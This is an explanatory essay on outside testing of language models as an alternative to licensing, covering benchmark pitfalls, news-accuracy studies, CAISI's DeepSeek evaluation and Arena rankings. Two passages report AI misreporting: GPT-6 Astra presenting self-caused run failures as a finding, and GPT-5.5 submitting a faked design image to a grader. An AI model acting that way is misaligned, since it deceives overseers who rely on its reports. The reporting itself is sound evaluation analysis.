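# Third-party testing of large language models as an alternative to licensing and bans

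## What third-party testing is, and what it would replace

In third-party testing of large language models, people outside an AI company examine its models and report what they find. A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce answers, computer code or actions in response to instructions. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called such models "large-scale statistical prediction machines" in written testimony to the US Congress, according to beSpacific's *Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing*. The model predicts a likely response to a request, much as a phone suggests the next word but on a far larger scale. The company or group that trains a model is its developer. An assessor is any outside person or body that tests or reviews the model or its developer.

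Supporters of third-party testing want assessors to test competing models rigorously and publish the results, and they expect customers, insurers and courts to act on those results. Members of Congress have also considered two stronger policies, licensing and bans. Licensing would require developers to get official permission before training or releasing a model. A ban would prohibit a kind of AI system, or its development or sale, regardless of test results.

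### Why buyers find models hard to judge

A wrong answer from a language model usually reads just like a right one. People take a plain statement as a confident one, and this alone may lead users to overestimate how reliable the answers are, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). Training can make this worse, because developers tune their models to the preferences of human raters, who often favor a confident-sounding answer whether or not it is correct.

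Asking the model how sure it is does not help much. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between the confidence models expressed in right answers and in wrong ones. Models expressed near-zero confidence in some wrong answers when a user supplied them, but up to 60% when the model had produced them itself. Readers can't rely on tone either, because earlier research on English, reviewed in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), found that models were less accurate when they used words of certainty.

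A model's score can also depend on how the problems are worded. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, reworded 500 problems from each of three standard tests without changing the correct answers, and gave every version to eight freely downloadable models. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved a problem about the total thickness of four books on a shelf in its original wording and in an elaborately polite version. When the same problem was written as a string of smaller questions, Phi-4 replied that it did not have enough information. On the 500 grade-school math problems as originally written, Phi-4 scored 93.4%. Its score falls to 38.2% if a problem counts only when the model solves every version, and rises to 99.2% if solving any one version is enough. The low figure reflects a harsh standard, since problems had about twenty rewordings on average and one wrong answer fails the whole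 problem, and all eight models were small. Still, a buyer who sees only the 93.4% cannot tell that this range exists.

A model's score also depends on the software around it, which engineers call a harness or scaffold. This software feeds the model information, runs its tools and controls when it stops. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, its developer's own coding product. That 9.5-point gap is larger than the 4.9 points separating six leading models when all of them used the standard harness. This is a position paper arguing a case, and the effect varies between benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models agreed across different scaffolds,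 with 1 as perfect agreement, and found values from 0.151 on one benchmark to 0.852 on another.

Developers also keep changing their products. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an assessor's accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Their paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposes outside checks on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Large customers, insurers and investors are not much better placed than individuals to judge a product's safety, since many relevant details are confidential and take expertise to interpret. Brundage and colleagues expect adverse selection, because buyers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones that spend less on safety and make similar claims.

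### Five kinds of checking

People who work on AI policy use "audit", "red teaming" and "evaluation" almost interchangeably, as Bogen (2025) complains in *Assessing AI*. The table separates five activities that people sometimes call testing.

| Activity | What the assessor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark testing | Gives models a fixed set of tasks and applies a fixed scoring rule | Eight models answer the same 500 math problems |
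| Red teaming | Searches deliberately for inputs or conditions that make a model fail | A tester tries one disguise after another for a request the model should refuse |
| Audit | Checks whether a developer does what a stated standard, or its own published policy, says | An assessor inspects records to see whether a company ran the safety tests it had promised |
| Certification | Attests that a product meets a standard, usually with a mark that buyers can see | An electronic toy carries a seal showing that it meets radio-interference rules |
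| Incident investigation | Works out, after a failure, what happened and why | A chatbot invents a harassment charge against a professor, and an investigator traces the cause |

A benchmark score allows comparison between models, but only on the tasks the benchmark includes. A red team can prove that a failure exists by finding it, but a team that finds nothing may not have looked hard enough. Red teaming also has two different aims, as Bogen explains. Discovering harms that nobody foresaw requires a broad group of testers who are free to choose their own approach, while specialists following a strict protocol may be better at checking whether a particular safeguard holds. If a company says only that it "red-teamed" its model, readers can't tell which of these it did.

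A developer with a poor model can do well in an audit if the standard is lax. Auditors also often rely on evidence that someone else produced. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, distinguishes generating facts from analyzing evidence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, generated facts when it evaluated the Chinese developer DeepSeek. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, analyzed evidence when it reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. Shlegeris suspects that the two jobs need different skills and doubts that one organization should do both.

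### From a test to a safer product

Suppose an assessor finds that one model invents drug interactions more often than its rivals do. Two things could happen next.

In the publication route, the assessor publishes the result. If the result is bad, hospitals might buy a competing model, an insurer might raise the developer's premium, and a patient's lawyer might cite the finding in court. The developer fixes the model after losing money, or earlier, to avoid the loss. In the permission route, an official compares the result with a legal standard and decides whether the developer may release the model.

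The publication route can fail at more points. Somebody has to publish the results, and Brundage and colleagues observe that when assessors depend on a developer for non-public information, the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Buyers then have to notice the result, understand it and have a real alternative. Insurers have to be willing to cover the risk, and some exclude harms from AI altogether. The permission route needs none of this and can stop a product before anyone is hurt. But it depends heavily on one decision, and an official who sets the standard badly keeps a useful product from everybody or gives a dangerous one the government's approval.

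The decision to license a model and the decision to buy one both rely on the same test, so the test's faults affect both. A score that drops sharply when someone rewords the questions is a weak basis for either decision.

Brundage and colleagues present auditing as a complement to regulation, and they add that it needs meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply. Anyone who proposes published tests as a full alternative to licensing is claiming more than they do.

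### How the choice arose in 2023

Both routes came up on May 16, 2023, when a Senate subcommittee questioned Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. Altman proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. The agency would enforce safety standards, including tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape. Last, he proposed independent audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency.

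So the best-known call for licensing was also a call for outside testing, and it was narrower than the headlines suggested. Altman's written testimony, quoted in Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI 'Licenses'*, used the phrase "licensing or registration", and registration is usually a much lighter duty. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the license was for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AI with humanlike abilities across the board), not for what models could do at the time.

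Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, instead suggested that independent labs test existing models and issue scorecards or "nutrition labels", so that competition would reward accuracy. He cited the government's published tests of face recognition software as a precedent. Altman called it a great idea. Marcus agreed but saw a technical obstacle. The more of the tested material a model has trained on, the less the test shows about how it will handle something new, so labels would require developers to disclose their training data. Marcus also wanted a safety review like that of the Food and Drug Administration before any product reached roughly 100 million people, which would again require developers to get permission.

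Others in the room wanted neither. Montgomery asked for rules on particular high-risk uses of AI, not on the technology itself. Senator Josh Hawley said that industries usually end up controlling the agencies that regulate them, and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more.

Objections to licensing followed within days. Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* argued that compliance costs would protect OpenAI from newcomers, that a government able to license chatbots could punish speech it disliked, and that China would gain ground. It added that existing agencies had already promised to apply existing law to AI. At the hearing, Altman had tried to address the concern about competition by proposing a threshold that would exempt small firms and open-source projects. Americans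 for Prosperity objected that this would give startups a reason to stay small. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* contrasted Altman's plan with the European Union's proposal, which mainly addressed consumer-facing applications rather than the underlying models.

Tom Wheeler, who oversaw more than three million radio licenses as chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), argued against licensing AI in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). He wrote that a license is "an act of exclusion", and that broadcasters had gradually worn away the public duties that once came with theirs. Freely available models would also escape the system, as pirate radio stations do. But Wheeler still wanted binding standards for the effects of AI and a new federal agency to enforce them, rather than leaving matters to buyers. He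 wanted this to work like the FCC's certification of electronic goods. The talking toy Tickle Me Elmo, for example, had to avoid causing harmful interference but could otherwise work however its maker liked.

The counterproposal most relevant to third-party testing came from Anjana Susarla, a researcher on social media and AI, who suggested in The Conversation that the government license auditors instead of AI companies. Auditing would become a profession with credentials, training and standards of practice, and Congress would impose accountability through disclosure, much as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did for corporate reporting. An official would decide who may check a model, but nobody would need permission to release one. This removes the strongest complaint about moats but not the danger of capture, since whoever licenses the auditors could be captured instead. Susarla also warned that narrow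 audits could merely promote "the appearance of compliance". The proposal did not specify what should happen if a licensed auditor reports that a model is unsafe.

Blumenthal and Hawley nevertheless chose licensing in the framework they published later that year. The FRONTIER Act has since brought the idea of licensed assessors to Congress (Fortune, 2026).

### Harm to the user and harm to others

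Much of the disagreement comes from people having different harms in mind. Rep. Liccardo's office published an opinion piece that covers both common risks, such as biased decisions and privacy violations, and catastrophic ones, such as spreading blueprints for biological weapons. Who gets hurt matters most in judging the publication route.

An accuracy failure mostly hurts the user. A lawyer whose model invents a precedent suffers the consequences, and so has good reason to look up test results and switch to a better product. A catastrophic failure, such as a model that helps someone make a weapon or attack a power grid, mostly hurts people who never chose the product, and the customer may lose nothing. A malicious customer may even prefer the model with the weakest safeguards and can use published red-teaming results to find it. Unless courts or insurers make developers pay for harm to strangers,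 test results for catastrophic failures put little market pressure on them.

The line between the two kinds of failure is blurry. Marcus told the senators about a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. That was an accuracy failure, but the victim was not the user. Likewise, a patient whose doctor relies on a bad answer did not choose the model. The two kinds of failure still need separate tests, because an improvement on one can increase the risk of the other. A model that answers biology questions more accurately is more useful to a student, but also to someone trying to make a pathogen.

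## Measuring how accurate competing models are

An accuracy test asks several models the same questions and counts how many each one gets right. Several of the choices the assessor has to make can change which model scores highest.

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers that ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

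### Questions and correct answers

A test can predict how a product will perform for a buyer only if the questions resemble the buyer's own. The broadcasters started with searches their audiences had made and chose 30 questions that most of the participating organizations had covered, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They did not select questions for difficulty or try to trick the assistants.

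The test differed from everyday use in two ways. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI assistants from their websites lifted the blocks for the test. An ordinary user asking the same question may get an answer based on worse sources.

The headline figure also depends on the mix of questions. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" With more questions of one type or the other, the same four products could have scored much better or much worse.

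The assessor also needs correct answers to compare responses with. A math problem has a fixed answer, but the right answer to a news question can change overnight. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer. The broadcasters dated every answer and told the journalists to judge it by the facts on that day, so that no assistant lost marks over later events. Some questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", have no agreed answer, but a grader can still check the facts in the response and whether it separates fact from opinion.

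### Fixing the model and repeating the run

ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI regularly changes the model behind it. The broadcasters used the free versions on default settings, because that is probably what most people use. At the time, ChatGPT ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran 2.5 Flash. Copilot and Perplexity didn't let free users choose a model, and the report doesn't name the models they used. By October 16, 2025, shortly before the report came out, ChatGPT's default had changed to a version of GPT-5.

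CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's testing body, had tighter control when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. It ran its own copy of the model on cloud hardware, with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It then repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests and got the same result, which suggests it had set the model up properly. In tests where the models worked as agents, carrying out many steps with software tools, CAISI controlled both the harness and the amount of text each model could process.

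Such limits matter because a model that runs out of budget fails for reasons unrelated to its ability. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set the budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

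One run is rarely enough, because language models choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave each model three attempts at 21 programming tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 57, so one lucky run could change the ranking.

Some buyers care more about consistency than about average performance. Toloka, a company that sells AI evaluation, counts a task as solved only if the model succeeds in all five runs. Its *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports that Claude Fable 5 solved 57.8% of a set of business tasks by that rule and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.1%. These scores aren't comparable with Kryukov and Petrov's because the tasks differ, but the rule alone can lower scores a lot. A model with a 90% chance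 of success on every run would pass all five only 59% of the time.

### Who marks the answers

An answer key is the cheapest way to grade a model's answers. It works for math and multiple-choice questions, and anyone who applies it gets the same score, but it can't grade open-ended writing, such as a paragraph about tariffs.

The broadcasters had 271 journalists rate the answers for accuracy, sourcing, the separation of fact from opinion, editorializing and context. The journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. Gemini, for instance, wrote in an answer to the BBC that buying disposable vapes would become illegal, when the new law banned selling them.

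Project teams then reviewed every significant problem the journalists had flagged, which would have removed unfair complaints but was less likely to catch errors the journalists had missed. The graders' employers also had a stake in the result, since they fear losing audiences to AI assistants and want more control over how the assistants use their work. Hiding the assistants' names prevents graders from favoring one of the four, but a grader could still be too hard on all of them.

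Assessors who can't afford hundreds of experts often use another language model as the grader. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* warns that an AI judge has the same limitations as the models it grades. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image of a 3D design. Catching the fake required opening the project file and inspecting the geometry, which a judge that can't reliably operate the design software won't do. The same piece cites OpenAI's GDPval, a test built from professional tasks, where the automated grader agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another.

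A judge's mistakes mostly add noise if they fall evenly on all the models. A judge that favors some models is worse, because it can change the ranking. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that models preferred their own output to better work by humans.

### Wrong answers and declined answers

The simplest score is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn no credit, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

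| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share right | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 700 | 300 | 0 | 70% | 400 |
| Cautious | 650 | 100 | 250 | 65% | 550 |

The bold model has the higher share of right answers, but the cautious model scores higher if each wrong answer loses more than a quarter of a point. If each wrong answer cancels a right one, the cautious model leads by a wide margin.

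The size of the penalty determines how sure a model should be before it answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points and a declined one earns nothing, a model with probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points from answering. That is positive only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 9, only when it is more than 90% sure. The first threshold may be enough for someone settling a bet, but a pharmacist would want something closer to the second. A heavy penalty can also favor a program that never answers. At a penalty of 9, the bold model scores −2,000 and the cautious one −250, while a program that declined every question would score 0.

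No single penalty suits every buyer. An assessor who publishes all three counts lets buyers apply their own.

Assistants now decline fewer questions. In the news test they refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC round. The EBU and BBC also cite NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which found that chatbots declined 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later. NewsGuard connected the change to a rise in false answers. Researchers at OpenAI, whom the broadcasters quote, blame training and testing methods that "reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty". The news test did not correct this incentive, because the broadcasters left refusals out of their figures.

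The published counts can still show how a penalty affects the scores of real products. In the table below, an answer with no inaccuracies counts as right, one with a significant inaccuracy counts as wrong, and one with only minor inaccuracies scores zero. The last two columns are calculated from these counts, as a percentage of each assistant's answers.

| Assistant | No inaccuracy | Significant inaccuracy | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
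|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 54% | 16% | 37 | 5 |
| Copilot | 53% | 18% | 35 | −2 |
| Gemini | 48% | 14% | 34 | 6 |
| ChatGPT | 47% | 20% | 27 | −13 |

Gemini gave fewer fully accurate answers than Copilot, but also fewer seriously misleading ones. As the penalty rises from 1 to 3, Gemini moves from third place to first. With a penalty of 3, it leads Perplexity by about one point, which is too little to mean much.

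### How large a gap has to be

The questions in a test are a sample of those people might ask, and a different sample would have produced different scores. The standard error estimates how much a result would typically vary from one sample to another. As a rule of thumb, a gap between two models is convincing when it is at least about twice its standard error.

Suppose model A gets 820 of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 790. If A and B had each answered a separate set of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the gap would be

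√(0.82 × 0.18/1,000 + 0.79 × 0.21/1,000) ≈ 0.018,

or about 1.8 percentage points. The 3-point gap is only 1.7 times as large. The plausible range for the true gap runs from about −0.5 to 6.5 points, so B might really be the better model.

But A and B answered the same questions, and the assessor can use that.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 730 | 90 |
| **A wrong** | 60 | 120 |

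The models had the same result on 850 questions, which therefore say nothing about which one is better. All the evidence is in the other 150, where A won 90 and B won 60. The standard error for this paired comparison is

√(90 + 60 − (90 − 60)²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.012,

or about 1.2 points. The gap is now about two and a half times its standard error, and the plausible range is roughly 0.6 to 5.4 points. A is ahead. Tossing a coin gives the same intuition, since 150 tosses of a fair coin would seldom come up heads 90 times.

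The paired method needs each model's result on every question, so a reader who sees only overall scores of 82% and 79% can't use it. This gives assessors a practical reason to publish results question by question, or at least the paired error.

Standard errors are also too small when answers are not independent. Three runs of 21 tasks provide less evidence than 63 different tasks would. The broadcasters' 2,709 answers came from only 30 questions asked in many languages, and a question that was unusually hard for Gemini in one language was probably hard in most of the others. Standard errors don't account for flaws in the test, such as an incorrect answer key.

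### The news results

Gemini did worst overall in the EBU and BBC test, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Sourcing accounts for most of the difference. Significant sourcing problems, which include giving no direct source, affected 72% of Gemini's answers and no more than 24% for any rival. Gemini therefore had by far the most answers that a reader could not check, although it had the fewest that were seriously inaccurate.

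Gemini also did poorly on quotations. Of its 290 answers that contained a direct quotation, 20% got the quotation badly wrong, compared with 4% of Copilot's 190. When the broadcasters combined errors in quotations with other inaccuracies, the four assistants had nearly the same error rates, from 18% to 22%.

The BBC had run a similar test about six months earlier, and comparing the two rounds gives a rough idea of progress. The share of BBC answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. That 14-point improvement is convincing, because its standard error is about 4 points. The share with serious inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%, but this drop is less than twice its standard error and could be chance.

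The two rounds also differed in ways that a formula can't correct. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second, which may hide some of the progress. But the second round had fewer questions about breaking stories, which assistants handle badly, and that may make the progress look larger than it was.

These results are now old. The assistants gave their answers in May and June 2025, but the EBU was still quoting the 45% figure at a United Nations side event in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The main constraint on testing is journalists' time, and the broadcasters say that future rounds need to be faster and more frequent.

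### DeepSeek V4 Pro against American models

Tests with automatic scoring can keep up with new models better. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, comparing it with three American models on nine benchmarks, and published the results on May 1.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
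| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% | no score |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Math | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Math | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| SMT 2025 | Math | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
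| Overall rating | | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

The overall rating comes from a method that psychologists developed for school exams. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task is 1/(1 + *e*^−(ability − difficulty)), and finds the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task that best fit the results. CAISI scaled the ratings so that a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. Claude Opus 4.6 is 199 points above DeepSeek, so on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, Opus should succeed about 75% of the time.

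DeepSeek's own figures made V4 Pro look about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI placed it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. They had chosen different tests, and V4 Pro did best on those DeepSeek selected for its own report. CAISI had committed to its list before it saw any results, a precaution that is especially important when a US government body compares a Chinese model with American ones. The list also included two sets of tasks that are not public, PortBench and part of ARC-AGI-2, so the models are unlikely to have trained on the answers.

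Even an honest overall rating depends on how the subjects are weighted. Each of the five subjects counted equally, so the one cybersecurity benchmark mattered as much as all three math contests together. DeepSeek is 7.7 points behind Opus when scores are averaged by subject, but 4.8 points behind in a plain average of the nine scores. Both methods are reasonable. A buyer who wanted a model only for math would care more that DeepSeek beat Opus in all three contests, although scores so close to 100% leave little room to separate the models.

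The ± figures are 95% ranges. DeepSeek rates 51 points above GPT-5.4 mini, but if the two errors are independent, the range on that difference is about ± 54, so the test doesn't quite establish that DeepSeek is the better model. A buyer may then choose between them on price. On tasks that both models solved, DeepSeek was cheaper in five of the seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

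### From benchmark scores to a buyer's own work

A test can give a precise score but measure the wrong thing. Researchers call a test valid if it measures what they want to know. A buyer usually wants to know how well a model will do the buyer's own work.

Epoch AI has compared GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the models' order depends on the subject. GPT-6 Astra led on the overall index by 166 to 164 but trailed on software engineering by 164 to 167.

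Epoch also gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, experiment design, short research reports, interactive data tools and research on data centers. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, and then had one attempt with no human help. Epoch graded the results against the checklist it would apply to an employee.

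In October 2026 Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the checklist on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier items and missed the hard ones. Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision. For example, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style and still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. The average excludes a basic chart-making task that Epoch dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates that work.

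A month later Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on the index. On real tasks graded by hand, Astra averaged 65% and Fable scored 17 points higher, according to Hong. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the key findings.

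Someone choosing between the two models by the index alone would have had no reason to prefer either. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Neither is true of a request to design an informative experiment, where much of the work is deciding what to do.

The 17-point gap is not a reliable general measure of the difference, however, because the tasks are few and come from one small research organization. If the gap between two models typically varied by 30 points from task to task, the standard error over 11 tasks would be about 9 points. Another test of professional work had the opposite winner. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design, but rated it poor at software engineering.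 After reading both tests, a chip designer and a research group could reasonably buy different models.

Tests designed for particular professions come closer to what such buyers need, and models can score much lower on them. APEX-Agents tests sustained work in consulting, investment banking and law. Gemini 3 Flash had the best score in January 2026, at 24%, according to BusinessGhana's *Are AI agents ready for the workplace*. GPT-5.2 scored 23%, a difference too small to be a good reason for choosing between them. Newer models have since replaced both.

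A large buyer can also run its own test. Suppose a law firm gives two models 200 tasks from its old files, and exactly one of them succeeds on 15% of the tasks. The standard error of the difference between their success rates is then about 2.7 percentage points, so the firm could detect a difference of 5 or 6 points. Its lawyers would have to mark 400 answers, and repeat the work when the developers released new versions.

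## Public rankings and why scores can mislead

Rather than mark 400 answers themselves, most buyers will look at a public ranking, which reduces many comparisons to one ordered list. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, builds its rankings by asking the public to vote on pairs of answers. The company Artificial Analysis averages the results of nine benchmarks.

### From votes to ratings

Visitors to Arena's free website type a question, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better answer. They learn which models wrote the answers only after voting, as *Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains. By November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) had collected 9,241,799 votes on 427 models in its ranking for everyday chat.

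A plain percentage of wins would overrate a model that mostly met weak opponents. Arena instead uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each model a strength *s* and sets the chance that A beats B at *s*_A/(*s*_A + *s*_B). Arena reports strength on the scale chess players know as Elo, where a rating *R* is 400 × log₁₀ *s* plus a constant. The formula then becomes

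P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A computer finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. With a 50-point lead, A's chance is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.125)), or about 57%.

| Rating lead | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 7 points (first over second place, November 2026) | 51% |
| 26 points (first over tenth place, November 2026) | 54% |
| 50 points | 57% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 400 points | 91% |

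In November, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first for chat on Arena with 1,527 points and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked tenth with 1,501, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. With a gap of 26 points, voters would be expected to prefer the tenth-placed model in 46 of every 100 contests between the two.

Even the order of the top two models was uncertain. Carbon's rating had a margin of error of ±10 points, and the rating of second-place Gemini 4 Argon had a margin of ±5. If the errors are independent, Carbon's lead was plausibly between about −4 and 18 points. Arena also publishes a "rank spread", the best and worst place each model could hold given the margins of error. In one snapshot of the chat ranking, the seventh-place model had a spread of 3 to 14.

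The formula also predicts results for models that have never been compared directly. If A leads B by 50 points and B leads C by 50, A should win 64% of its contests with C. This works only if a model's strength carries over between opponents and tasks. But in the same week, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked seventh for chat and first for both web development and work as an agent.

### How an index combines tests

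Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the company builds its Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 gives each of four categories a quarter of the total.

| Category | What the tests involve | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | Long business projects; office automation; reading long documents | 15%, 5%, 5% |
| Coding | Changing real software; working at a command line | 15%, 10% |
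| Science | Scientific computing tasks; hard problems with exact answers | 15%, 10% |
| General | Factual recall, with credit for avoiding false answers; difficult exam questions | 15%, 10% |

The weights given to each category can decide which model leads a ranking. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 at 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability, for a total of 26.0. A hypothetical rival that scored 28 in every category would beat it under the official weights. If knowledge work counted for half and the other categories for a sixth each, Mistral would win by 30.9 to 28.

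The way a test's results are scaled changes how much the test affects an index, even when its stated weight stays the same. The test of long business projects produces an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis converts to a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A 100-point Elo lead therefore adds 5 percentage points to the test score and 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would have doubled the effect.

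The mix of tests in the index also changes quickly. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the largest weight, 20%, to GDPval-AA, a set of professional tasks. It has since dropped GDPval-AA from the index, although it still runs a version separately. In August, the company replaced the models that grade some of the answers, and scores rose slightly although the models being tested had not improved.

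Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for fields such as law, health care and finance as an alternative to one overall number. Each index weights abilities by how often they come up in that field's work.

### Leaked questions and tuning to the test

Popular tests are posted on public web pages, so their questions and answers can end up in the text a model learns from. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen by accident. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of problem but has memorized the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score 20% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%, and rank above an uncontaminated model that can solve 65%. Rewording the questions may expose contamination, but a lower score doesn't prove it, because models also do worse on new wording for other reasons.

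Arena should be harder to contaminate because visitors write new questions every day. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) checked how new the questions were. They combined several sources covering about 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 developers from January 2024 to April 2025. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena, and the paper discloses this. Of the questions Arena sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% came back word for word in January 2025. Counting very similar questions raised the share to 9%.

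A developer can raise a model's score without having the exact test questions, by training it on similar questions and the kind of answer that wins. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model in the same way, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena questions, using GPT-4o as the judge.

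| Training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge fell slightly. In its reply to the paper, Arena objected that ArenaHard has no human voters and doesn't represent the live ranking. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between the two. That correlation may not hold for a model tuned to one of them, so although the experiment is good evidence that such tuning works, it doesn't reliably show how many points the tuning would add on Arena itself.

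The two sides also disagreed about who gets the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of it, Google 19.2%, and fully open-source models 8.9%. Arena called this misleading and put the share of open models at 40.9%. Most of the disagreement is about definitions, because the paper has a separate category for models that anyone can download but whose developers keep other parts private. Those models received 29.7% by the paper's estimate, which brings the total for the two groups to 38.6%.

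### Publishing the best of many trials

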